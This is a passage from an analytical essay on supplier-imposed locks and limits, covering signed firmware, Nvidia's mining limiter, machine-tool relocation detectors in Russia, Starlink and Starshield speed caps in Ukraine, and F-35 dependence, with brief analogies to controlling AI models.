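Drone owners could remove a geofence by installing modified firmware. Many manufacturers try to prevent this by building devices that run only software the manufacturer has signed. Others fit a lock that disables the device under certain conditions, such as when someone moves it. In both cases the manufacturer keeps the key after the sale.

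### How a device checks a signature

A digital signature is a number that the maker calculates from the firmware using a secret key. A standard function first reduces the firmware, which may be millions of bytes long, to a much shorter number called a hash. Changing a single byte of the firmware gives a completely different hash. The maker calculates the signature from the hash and sends it with the firmware. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.

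In RSA, a widely used scheme, the two calculations are

signature = hash<sup>d</sup> mod n

hash = signature<sup>e</sup> mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The maker keeps d secret and puts e and n in the device. Suppose n is 33, d is 7 and e is 3, and the firmware's hash is 4. The maker calculates 4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The device calculates 16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096, which leaves 4. This matches the hash, so the device starts. If an owner alters the firmware and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the device does not start. Anyone can work out d in this example, because 33 is obviously 3 × 11. Real keys use an n of more than 600 digits, which is far harder to split into its factors.

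Signed firmware follows Bellovin's advice to keep the vital secret out of the lock. Someone who takes the device apart finds only the public key. Attackers therefore tend to look for a mistake in the checking program, or a way to run their own software after the check, rather than try to break the mathematics. They may also steal the secret key. In early 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its signing certificates, which criminals soon used to pass off malicious software as Nvidia's.

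### Why one break can spread

A manufacturer usually installs the same firmware on every unit of a model, so they all share any mistake in it. Someone looking for a mistake can practise on spare units, as pay-TV pirates do with cards. The result is a program or a set of instructions, which costs almost nothing to copy. If the work costs $500,000 and 100,000 owners use the result, the cost is $5 per owner.

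Nuclear weapons of the same type also share a design, so a thief who learned to bypass one PAL would know a lot about the others. But the thief would still have to get past the guards around each weapon. The government can also recall its weapons and change the locks, whereas a consumer device maker like DJI cannot make every customer install a fix.

Makers can give each unit its own key, so that a code stolen from one device unlocks only that device. This does not help if the program that checks the code has a flaw.

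### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining means running enormous numbers of calculations for a chance to earn new coins. Nvidia wanted its ordinary cards to go to gamers, and it sold separate cards for mining. The GeForce RTX 3060, released on 25 February 2021, had a limiter that recognised the pattern of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said that a secure exchange between the chip, the card's firmware and the driver (the program a computer uses to control the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

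Less than three weeks later, Nvidia lifted the limit by accident. It released a test version of the driver, 470.05, with internal development code that restored full mining speed in some set-ups. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Checking the driver's signature didn't help, because a signature only shows who approved the software, and Nvidia had approved this driver by mistake. An AI developer that keeps an unrestricted copy of a model for testing runs a similar risk.

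From May 2021 Nvidia sold cards with a revised limiter that did not work with the leaked driver. By August, miners had software that recovered about 70 per cent of the full mining speed. In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, released a program that any owner could download to recover all of it. Ethereum ended mining four months later, so the revised limiter held at least partly for most of the time it mattered. It is unclear whether it helped more gamers get cards, since miners could also buy older Nvidia cards, or cards from its rival AMD, without a limiter.

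### Machine tools that stop when someone moves them

Machine tools cut, drill or press metal into shape. In a computer-controlled machine, an electronic controller moves the cutting tool along a programmed path, accurate to thousandths of a millimetre. Car makers and missile factories both use such machines. Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs* mentions reports that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had offered machining instructions for parts of a nuclear weapon. Such instructions are much more useful to someone who owns a machine precise enough to carry them out.

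Governments therefore require export licences for the more precise machines. A licence controls the first sale, but the buyer may resell the machine years later. Vernyi, who edited the trade magazine *American Machinist*, imagined a dealer with a client in Iran offering the owner of a respectable factory in Eastern Europe 25 per cent over the price, with no questions asked.

Some Japanese makers responded with a relocation detector, which disables the machine when someone moves it. Marubeni Citizen-Cincom began fitting them in 2001 to machines for Asian countries and made them standard in April 2007. In December 2007, Yamazaki Mazak announced that it would put one in every machine it built (IndustryWeek, *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance*, 2007). *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA),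 contains a standard notice for machines with detectors, so other makers probably use them too. Strong vibration can also stop the machine, according to the notice.

The patent *Start limiting device and machine tool* describes the main parts of a relocation lock. One unit detects that the machine has been moved, another blocks it from starting, and a third lifts the block when someone enters the right password. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* described a version with two sensors. A gyroscope locks the machine as soon as it senses movement. The owner then phones the maker for a code, which works only if GPS places the machine where the owner said it was. This design would catch an owner who lied about the new address, but designs vary, and a reader's comment is weak evidence about any of them.

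The procedure is meant to be a small nuisance for an honest owner. Vernyi explained in *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* that Mazak would readily give a new code to a customer who had moved a machine across the factory, but not to one who had moved it to Pyongyang. The maker has to be able to tell the two cases apart and to know who is asking for the code.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave exporters a reason to fit relocation detectors to these machines. Buyers normally promise to get the exporter's consent before moving a machine. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2009), a notice to exporters, relaxed this promise for machines with detectors. Buyers did not need consent to move such a machine within the same country, as long as nobody else acquired it or the right to use it. In return, the maker had to guarantee that the detector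 would catch even a move to another floor of the same building, keep the password to itself, and consult the exporter before giving it out. The exporter had to check that the buyer was keeping its promises about weapons.

In March 2014 METI went further and required detectors on some machines that exporters sent to Asian dealers before there was a final buyer. The rule newly allowed such sales to China and India, but it also applied to countries where dealers had not needed detectors before. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a petition from a Japanese trade-security organisation, asked METI to exempt seven of them, including Taiwan, Thailand and Singapore. Some companies had told CISTEC that a detector made their small lathes too expensive to compete. Others had no trained service staff abroad and would have to send someone from Japan to enter the password. METI had justified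 the rule by saying that buyers kept breaking their promises, and CISTEC replied that METI should punish the dealers responsible.

Breaches of these export pledges continued, and by 2021 machine tools accounted for almost all of them, according to JMTBA and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021). The two organisations asked METI not to count a move as a breach if the relocation detector had stopped the machine, arguing that a machine that cannot cut metal is no security risk. The exporter would send three photographs, of the whole machine, the state of the detector and the serial number. The argument holds only if nobody can bypass the detector, and the photographs would show only that the machine was locked when they were taken.

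### 1,400 machines in Russian weapons plants

StateWatch, a Ukrainian research centre, reported in *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified nearly 1,400 pieces of Western equipment at more than 160 Russian weapons plants. More than 80 per cent of the machines probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, judging by the dates on videos, leasing contracts and Russian procurement records that StateWatch cited. Morozova, Możański and Popovych (2026) wrote instead in *Arming the Enemy* that more than 1,400 machines had gone to 170 factories since the invasion. StateWatch's dating is more convincing because StateWatch explains its evidence.

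There is no public figure for how many of these machines had relocation detectors. There are also no confirmed reports of a detector stopping one of the machines, an insider unlocking one, or anyone defeating a detector. So although this is the largest collection of Western machine tools known to be making weapons for a sanctioned state, it provides little evidence of how well the detectors resist attack.

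The detector cannot prevent misuse of a machine that stays where the maker installed it. If a maker installed a machine in a Russian factory in 2017, the factory could go on using it to cut missile parts after 2022 without triggering the detector. More than 1,100 of the 1,400 machines probably arrived before the invasion, and a working detector would have made no difference for those that have stayed where the maker installed them.

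| Type of lock | What stops the machine | What it could do about a machine installed before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation detector | Someone moves it | Nothing, unless the factory moves it |
| Remote shut-off | The maker sends a command | Stop it, if the factory leaves it connected |
| Expiring code | The maker stops sending new codes | Stop it when the last code runs out |

An expiring code would suit the Russian case best, but every civilian customer would then depend on the maker to keep a factory running.

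The machines that arrived later, probably fewer than 280, are a better test of the detectors. Many came through other countries, the kind of diversion the detectors are supposed to stop. Morozova and the other reporters found 48 deliveries from Türkiye to Russia of machines made in Poland by DMG Mori, a German-Japanese manufacturer. When they posed as a supplier to the Russian army and asked a Turkish broker for one, he offered them a slightly used machine. If such machines had detectors, someone must have unlocked the machines or bypassed the detectors, because a buyer would not keep paying for machines that don't start.

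Many of the machine tools in Russia probably never had a relocation lock. The American research group C4ADS drew this conclusion in *War Machine* (2024) from Russia's continued imports of used machines. The machine-tool maker DMG Mori announced in May 2023 that it would ask customers to install a system that could switch off a machine if someone removed or dismantled it. A Russian weapons plant would have no reason to agree. In August 2024 the company said it was still "expanding" the installation of devices against unauthorised relocation (DMG Mori, 2024).

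Machines from the Japanese maker Tsugami raise the same question. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) reports that a Japanese government investigation found that more than 300 had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 were in Russia. The government told Tsugami to stop supporting machines in Russia, because nobody could disable them remotely. The machines could still have had relocation detectors, which work without a remote connection. But Tsugami also builds machines in China, and Japan's rules on detectors apply to exports from Japan, so some of these machines may not have needed one.

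The number in Russia is probably much higher than 30. Customs records in The Insider's *Yen don't stink* show shipments of Tsugami machines and parts to Russia rising from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, and almost all the equipment was new. At an assumed $150,000 per machine, $62 million would buy about 400 machines, or somewhat fewer if the parts are excluded.

Insiders could also have unlocked machines. The password system relies on the maker's staff and dealers, and DMG Mori lost control of some of them in Russia. The company said an internal investigation had found that employees there sold 122 Russian-built machines without management approval. It identified three buyers, all civilian. Agentstvo's *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools* (2023) reported that a certified DMG Mori partner with links to the company's Russian manager had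 serviced machines at arms plants in 2022. The Russian news outlet also cited a source who said the parent company knew about the sales and servicing. DMG Mori denies any involvement in illegal exports. None of this shows that anyone handed over an unlock code, but people who service a machine are well placed to ask for one.

Russian engineers may be able to bypass a detector by replacing the controller. According to ZN.UA's *Machine Tools for Iskanders*, companies in Almaz-Antey, a Russian maker of air-defence systems, plan to replace the control systems in Western machines. Their main aim is to keep the machines running without Western suppliers, but the replacement would also remove any lock built into the old controller. The new controller has to steer the machine as accurately as the old one, which is difficult. Russian factories still prefer controllers from Fanuc, a Japanese company.

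They can also buy a different machine. China supplied 80–90 per cent of Russia's machine tool imports in 2023 and 2024, according to a Ukrainian study summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*. Many Chinese machines contain controllers from Fanuc or Germany's Siemens. Fanuc and Siemens could therefore put a lock in machines they don't build, though they would risk losing customers in China, one of the largest markets for machine tools.

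Withholding service has had some effect. Kalashnikov, the Russian arms maker, reported trouble with supplies and maintenance in 2022 and began making more of its own machines. B4Ukraine's 2023 appeal, *Block Western CNCs, then Russia’s arsenal fails*, called on makers to go further by installing GPS trackers and ending software updates in Russia. In April 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence proposed mandatory GPS systems that would keep a machine from running without authorisation, and inspections by the maker, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Exposes German, Japanese and Other Tech Still Powering Russia’s War Machine*. GPS works poorly inside a steel-roofed factory, and a determined user could feed the receiver false signals. Inspections might be more useful, though a maker would struggle to inspect a plant in Russia during the war.

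### The harvesters from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm equipment, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each, from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. Some of the equipment went to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where the harvesters would not start because they had been locked remotely. The account comes from an unnamed source who spoke to CNN, and TechYes' *Russian troops steal millions farm equipment ukraine disabled remotely john deere* repeated it.

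The same source said the thieves were in touch with consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. Whether they succeeded is unknown. The lock worked for at least a few weeks against people who seem not to have expected it, but it did not stop them from selling the harvesters for parts.

Computers control most functions of a modern tractor, and some John Deere replacement parts will not work until a technician authorises them with the company's software. For years, only Deere's dealers had the full version. VICE reported in 2017 that American farmers were getting around the restriction with unofficial software from Eastern Europe, some of it from Ukraine. In August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes took full control of the touchscreen computer from a Deere tractor and ran the video game *Doom* on it. The demonstration did not unlock a stolen harvester, but it showed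 how much control a skilled person could gain with physical access to Deere equipment.

### The owners' case against the locks

American farmers wanted to get past the firmware locks on their tractors so they could make repairs without a dealer. A farmer can lose part of the crop when a tractor breaks down during harvest, and waiting for a dealer to clear an error code increases the loss. A lock that only the dealer can open also lets the dealer charge more for the repair.

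Machine tool owners have similar complaints. Mazak's American president, Brian Papke, acknowledged that buyers might expect a detector to reduce a machine's resale value. A workshop that buys a used machine needs the original maker's cooperation to start it, even if the sale is legal, so it depends on the maker staying in business and responding to requests.

Makers have a stronger argument for withholding the code that resets a relocation detector than for restricting ordinary repair software. A tool that let any owner reset the detector would also let a smuggler reset it, whereas a farmer who can clear an engine fault threatens nobody. Makers can give owners the repair tools and keep only the reset code. Owners would still want a deadline for the maker to answer requests for the code, and someone to appeal to if it refuses.

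American law has given owners more rights, mainly on repair. Colorado passed the first state law requiring makers of farm equipment to give owners the tools and software for repairs, effective January 2024. New York, Minnesota, California, Oregon and other states have passed repair laws that mainly cover consumer electronics.

Farmers also sued Deere over the cost of repairs. In April 2026 the company agreed to settle the class action by paying $99 million and making repair software available to farmers for ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission and two states had filed a separate suit in January 2025, accusing Deere of using its control over repair software to push farmers towards its dealers.

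The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted software, even in a machine they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and since 2015 these have covered the repair of tractors. A farmer may break the lock to fix a tractor, but a company still may not sell a tool for doing it. In 2024 campaigners asked for a similar exemption for all commercial and industrial equipment. They got one only for machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants, such as soft-ice-cream machines, so it does not cover a workshop repairing a locked lathe.

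## Limits the supplier can change from afar: satellite links and exported weapons

A relocation detector or a mining limiter is inside a machine, where the owner can study it and look for a way around it. Some devices also need a live service, such as a satellite link, and the supplier can enforce a limit by withholding that service. The supplier controls this kind of limit from its own computers, out of the holder's reach, and can change it overnight. Both armies in Ukraine experienced such a change in 2026.

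### How Starlink enforces a rule

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Users connect to a network of thousands of satellites, a few hundred kilometres up, through flat antennas called terminals. Each terminal has a unique ID linked to a customer's account. In Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, a volunteer who used to build internet networks in the United States said that SpaceX knows exactly where each terminal is. The company needs at least a rough location because the satellites aim their beams at small areas of the ground.

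Two positions are enough to calculate a speed:

speed = distance between the positions ÷ time between them

SpaceX can easily tell a terminal on a flying drone from one in a trench, because a drone at 90 km/h moves 250 metres in ten seconds and satellite navigation is usually accurate to within several metres. Speed alone does not show whether a moving terminal is on a drone or an ambulance.

SpaceX has not published exactly how it checks speeds, and part of the check may run in the terminal. But anyone who altered the terminal would still need the network to accept it. If the terminal reported a position far from its real one, the satellites would aim at the wrong place. If it copied another terminal's identity, the same customer would appear to be in two places at once. Users of a hosted AI model similarly depend on the developer, whose servers run the model.

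### Russia's smuggled terminals

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but by 2024 Russian troops were using terminals that suppliers had brought in through other countries and registered to front men, according to *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026). The troops used the terminals mainly for communications at first, but in late 2025 they began mounting them on attack drones. This let pilots steer the drones by live video far behind the front and made the drones hard to jam. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly using Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people, according to The Insider's *No connection*.

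SpaceX could not switch off every Starlink terminal near the front without cutting off Ukrainian troops, who depended on the service even more than the Russians did. Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, and only half came through official channels, so a terminal with a foreign account might belong to either army. DJI had faced the same problem with a geofence over Ukraine.

SpaceX introduced the restrictions in stages, so reports give different dates for when they started. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said on 29 January that his ministry was working with SpaceX on the problem. By 31 January, SpaceX was cutting off terminals that moved too fast. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the minister, called this a temporary emergency measure that Ukraine had requested, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*. Fedorov announced a list of approved terminals on 2 February.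 SpaceX disconnected the others on 5 February, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research centre.

Most reports put the speed cut-off at 90 km/h, while TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* gives 75 to 90 km/h. The cut-off was just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones on which Russia had been mounting terminals. The limit also affected Ukrainian vehicles. The ministry said even approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, according to *Starlink registration*, a news report on its instructions.

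The approved list let SpaceX treat the two armies differently. Ukrainian soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, a military software system, while civilians went to public service centres. SpaceX initially received updates only once a day, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Starlink terminals on the whitelist remain operational*, so a newly registered user might have to wait. Some Ukrainian units lost service because they had not registered in time, but Beskrestnov said this caused no serious problems.

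### What happened at the front

People on both sides said the cut-off hurt Russian troops. Beskrestnov called it a disaster for them, and a spokesman for Ukraine's 118th Brigade said Russian fire had fallen noticeably, according to NV's *Russian battlefield operations crippled after Starlink service cut*. Russian military bloggers had less reason than Ukrainian officials to exaggerate the damage, and one of them, Alexander Sladkov, wrote that control of troops in some sectors had fallen back to its 2022 level. A Russian deputy defence minister said the drone forces were as effective as ever, but other pro-war Russians dismissed this as public relations.

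The battle statistics are weaker evidence. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February, which The Insider presents as a significant drop. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the drop was a return to fairly normal levels after an unusually violent day. It also came three days before SpaceX disconnected the unapproved terminals.

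Ukraine retook territory in the south soon afterwards. Estimates of the area retaken in the first week range from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres. NATO officials credited the Starlink cut-off, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, so it is hard to say how much the cut-off contributed.

The effect on drones is clearer. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, had regularly published videos of Starlink-guided strikes 50 to 250 km behind the front, but stopped publishing them when the limits took effect. Ukrainian troops also noticed that Molniya drones were no longer hitting supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region.

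### Fake registrations and slower satellites

Russian units tried to get valid registrations, the equivalent of picking a lock. They paid Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names, and one Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 cases in which this had worked. A Ukrainian government office said Russians were also blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals. Ruslan Leviev, who heads an investigative group that follows the war, thought soldiers might be able to change a terminal's serial number, but there is no public evidence of how well this worked.

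Trying to reconnect was also risky. A group of Ukrainian hackers set up fake registration services on Telegram, a messaging app, and collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals. They also received almost $6,000 in fees and identified 31 Ukrainians who were willing to help the Russians. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation. Unlike someone trying to unlock a stolen tractor, who can work in private, anyone trying to regain access to a live service has to contact the network to test a workaround.

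By 9 February, Russia was sending large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front as substitutes for Starlink, Beskrestnov said. These satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, so a signal from the pilot travels about 72,000 km to reach the drone, which takes about a quarter of a second. The picture takes as long to come back, and a drone flying at 40 m/s covers about 20 metres in that half second. Starlink satellites are about 550 km up, so the signal travels for only a few thousandths of a second each way.

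Soldiers complained that the Yamal dishes were expensive, slow and easily knocked out of line by wind, and the dishes were large enough to reveal command posts to Ukrainian drones. Other units went back to radios, fibre-optic cable and field telephones, which were worse than the service the limit had taken away. Ukrainians estimated that Russia might need up to six months to rebuild its command arrangements. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency rather than a collapse of command, and the evidence from those first weeks seems to support that.

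A Starlink terminal without a signal, like the one Russian soldiers used as a lunch table, is worth much less to a thief than the harvesters stolen from Melitopol, which could still be sold for parts.

### The cap on Ukraine's own terminals

Ukraine also uses Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink, which has stronger encryption but relies on the same satellites. The Pentagon is its largest customer. Ukraine had only a few thousand Starshield terminals in early 2026, but they were important for fast drones. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukrainian pilots use the terminals to steer interceptors into Russian attack drones and to strike targets up to about 200 km behind the front.

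On the night before 14 October, moving Starshield terminals began to lose their links without warning. Stanciuc's *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (2026) cites reports of failures at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and unit. The next day, a source in Ukraine's defence ministry said the service was working on the move again. Meduza interpreted this as a return to normal in *Starlink service for Ukraine's military fully resumes* (2026). Another person in the ministry told Reuters that the service worked only up to 160 km/h (100 mph). The second account was more accurate, since President Volodymyr Zelensky still reported a cap at that speed on 17 October.

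An interceptor limited to 160 km/h cannot catch a Shahed from behind, because even the propeller-driven version flies at about 180 km/h, and Russia's jet-powered version flies at about 400 km/h. The interceptor can still meet a drone flying towards it, but only if it starts close enough to the drone's path. Before the limit, some of Ukraine's most-used drones flew twice as fast as it allows. Halving an interceptor's speed halves the distance it can cover in a few minutes of warning, so each launch site protects roughly a quarter of the area it did before.

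The cap also stopped some attacks on Russian forces. One commander said his unit had halted strikes with Hornet drones, including strikes in which one Starlink-equipped drone relayed signals to others beyond ordinary radio range.

### Who ordered it?

Washington and SpaceX gave several explanations. The table draws on *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026), *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (Associated Press in ABC News, 2026), and *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (h.ua, 2026).

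| Who | Account of the October cap |
|---|---|
| Two US officials and a Western official, speaking anonymously | Someone in the White House ordered it, and Pentagon leaders received a message that Ukraine's service had to be slowed |
| A senior US official | The president never made such a request |
| The White House | It was a "technical malfunction" |
| Elon Musk | The US government owns and controls Starshield, and the military or the president decides any limits |
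| President Trump | He did not order the cap, and nobody should blame Musk |
| Vice President Vance | Hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk |
| Secretaries Rubio and Hegseth | The administration was not involved |

The cap looks much more like a deliberate setting than a malfunction. Zelensky said Ukraine had run speed tests on vehicles with Starshield terminals in other European countries, and that the terminals worked normally there. A fault would probably not begin at Ukraine's border, or at exactly 100 mph.

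It is less clear who chose the limit. The anonymous officials' account fits what Musk said, and a senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had also heard that the White House made the decision. But the officials did not name who gave the order or who carried it out. Musk separately accused Ukraine of using ordinary Starlink for lethal attacks, against its terms of service, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". That might explain a limit on civilian terminals, but not one on Starshield.

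The cap's timing suggests a motive, because Washington had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed those attacks for high fuel prices before the November midterm elections. *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reports that Zelensky saw the cap as retaliation for his refusal. Republican Senator Thom Tillis announced an inquiry into the Pentagon's role.

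On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry said full service was back and that it was recording stable links at speeds above 400 km/h. According to Первак's *ЗМІ повідомляють про зняття обмежень Starlink для України*, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Trump phoned Musk and urged him to lift the limits. Trump denied speaking to Musk. If the call took place, SpaceX probably had more control over the cap than Musk had suggested.

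### The cap returns

The relief lasted less than three weeks. On 12 November, Zelensky said that Ukrainian units had recorded several days of disruptions to Starshield. A Ukrainian official claimed that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new cap, while SpaceX said "There has been no change" (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). SpaceX told Ukraine that any trouble came from a technical issue. Zelensky did not believe this, and two soldiers told Cook that the limit was still in force.

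The cap's boundaries may have changed during November. On 13 November, Zelensky said it applied along the whole front line and in occupied territory (The Straits Times, *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine*, 2026). Two weeks later, a senior member of the Ukrainian military said it applied only over occupied territory (Myronyshena, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026). If so, the cap combined a speed limit with a geofence, and a drone flying at full speed could keep its link over land that Ukraine held but lose it on crossing the line. The cap was still in place on 27 November.

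A military source told Myronyshena that the changes had caused extremely high losses in some strikes and led commanders to cancel others. The FP-2, which can carry up to 200 kg and fly up to 700 km, was among the drones affected. Interceptor pilots said that more Shaheds were getting through. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands a Ukrainian army corps, had said in October that the changes affected military operations only briefly and mattered more for civilians, who depend on the interceptors to protect power stations.

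Zelensky told the BBC that he did not know who was politically responsible for the cap. He said each side blamed the other when Ukraine asked, and compared this to ping pong (Goncharova, 2026, *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*). This made the cap harder to negotiate away, because Ukraine could not tell whether it needed to persuade the White House, the Pentagon or Musk.

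Ukraine had already learned in 2022 that its supplier might withdraw service. According to Reuters' sources, Musk ordered a Starlink shutdown that autumn during the Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region, reportedly because he feared a Russian nuclear response. A service under American government control may have seemed safer, and it reduced Ukraine's dependence on Musk, but it gave the US government more power over Ukraine's access.

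There is no public report of either army getting the satellites to carry a link that the supplier had blocked. Russia got some terminals approved by fraud, but both armies generally had to fly more slowly, use another system or give up the mission. A limit on a live service is therefore harder for the holder to defeat than a lock inside the device, but it leaves the holder with very little protection if the supplier changes its policy. Ukraine, which had asked for such limits against Russia in January, was subject to one itself by October.

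### Launchers altered before delivery

A supplier can also build a limit into a weapon before handing it over. In 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS launchers, trucks that normally fire guided rockets to about 80 km. They can also fire a larger missile, ATACMS, with a range of up to 300 km. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered the 20 launchers it had sent so they could not fire long-range missiles. American officials feared that Ukraine might hit targets in Russia and widen the war.

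This limit was inside the launcher, so Ukraine's engineers could have tried to remove it, but there is no public report that they did. They had little to gain from removing it, because the United States had not given Ukraine any ATACMS. The alteration mattered mainly if another country that owned the missiles gave Ukraine some.

In October 2023 Ukraine fired its first ATACMS missiles, which the United States had quietly supplied. It is not publicly known whether technicians had restored the altered launchers or Ukraine used others. Either way, the limit ended when American policy changed, without Ukraine having to defeat it.

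Washington still restricted the missiles in other ways. Until November 2024 it barred Ukraine from firing them deep into Russia, an ordinary rule that Ukraine obeyed because it needed more missiles. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2023 that for most HIMARS strikes they relied on coordinates the United States provided or confirmed. This gave Washington some of the power of a satellite operator, and it used that power in early 2025 when it stopped sharing intelligence to pressure Ukraine over peace talks. A launcher still works without those coordinates, but its crew has to find targets by other means.

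### The F-35 and the "kill switch"

That suspension made other buyers of American weapons nervous, especially those flying the F-35, a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin. In March 2025, rumours spread in Europe that the United States could disable the aircraft remotely with a "kill switch". A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper Bild that this was more than a rumour, but offered no evidence. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no such switch. Belgium's chief of defence said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the idea.

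These denials come from the seller and from governments that had already chosen the aircraft, so they are not independent. Buyers also cannot inspect all of the software. Pakistani officers had the same worry about American nuclear locks. But no public evidence of a switch has appeared, and there are good reasons to doubt that one exists. F-35 pilots on combat missions try to avoid sending or receiving signals that might reveal the aircraft, so a remote command might not reach it. An enemy who discovered the command could also use it against American aircraft, if those had the switch too.

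The United States has less need of one because the F-35 depends on American support. Its owners need software updates, and a computer system with American servers helps them plan maintenance and order parts. Most of the spare parts come from a shared international stock that the Pentagon manages. The aircraft also needs mission data files, which describe the radars and other signals it may encounter. It compares what its sensors pick up with these files to identify threats and help the pilot avoid them. American specialists produce many of the files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where some allies have their own laboratory.

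An F-35 would still fly the day after the United States withdrew its support. But it might fail to recognise an enemy radar that was introduced, or whose signals were changed, after that. Broken parts would ground more aircraft each month. According to the US Government Accountability Office, even with full support only about 55 per cent of American F-35s were fit for a mission in early 2023, partly because of shortages of parts and repair capacity.

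Iran kept a shrinking number of F-14 fighters flying for about four decades after the United States stopped supplying parts following the 1979 revolution. The United States had delivered 79 of them before then, and Iran used them in its war with Iraq in the 1980s. It maintained them with smuggled parts, parts it made itself and parts from grounded aircraft. The F-35 relies much more on software and data, so it would probably lose its military value sooner after a cutoff, though nobody has tested this.

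In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, but did not explain how. Even if he is right, a country that altered the software would still need spare parts and information about new threats, such as a new Russian radar. Israel has reduced its dependence on the supplier by negotiating the right to install its own electronic systems and do more of its own maintenance, which most buyers are not allowed to do.

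Buyers seem to accept this dependence partly because their aircraft could keep flying for a while after support stopped. They could use that time to negotiate, find parts or buy something else, whereas Ukraine's drone pilots lost their links overnight. American suppliers are also wary of withdrawing support lightly, because other customers would notice and might buy elsewhere. That restraint is weaker when the customer has no good alternative, as Ukraine found with Starshield.

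State A's military AI could also depend on a live service that State B or a neutral third party could switch off. State A could not break its promise just by retraining the model, provided it had no other model that worked without the service. But State A would have to trust whoever controlled the switch not to use it for an unrelated purpose, such as winning a dispute over oil refineries.

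## Limits that states build into their own weapons under treaties

Some treaties have led states to alter their own weapons so that other countries can rely on what those weapons cannot do. These changes are closer to State A's promise than a PAL is, because the United States fitted PALs on its own initiative. One treaty requires certain landmines to switch themselves off. Another let the United States and Russia stop counting a bomber or submarine missile tube toward a nuclear limit if it could no longer carry or launch nuclear weapons.

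### Mines that switch themselves off

An ordinary anti-personnel mine, which explodes when someone steps on it or trips a wire, can stay dangerous for decades. In 1996 a group of states adopted Amended Protocol II, which tightened the rules on mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause needless injury or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a booklet from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, reprints the protocol.

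The protocol's Technical Annex requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, rockets or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. No more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

Suppose an aircraft scatters 1,000 mines and all of them arm. By day 30, at least 900 must have blown themselves up, which leaves up to 100. By day 120, no more than one may still work, so a backup mechanism has to disable 99 of those 100:

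share still working = share that fail to self-destruct × share of those that the backup misses

0.001 = 0.1 × 0.01

The annex sets a combined standard for self-destruction and the backup, so the more mines destroy themselves, the fewer the backup has to disable. If 99 per cent of 1,000 mines destroyed themselves, ten would be left and the backup would need to disable nine.

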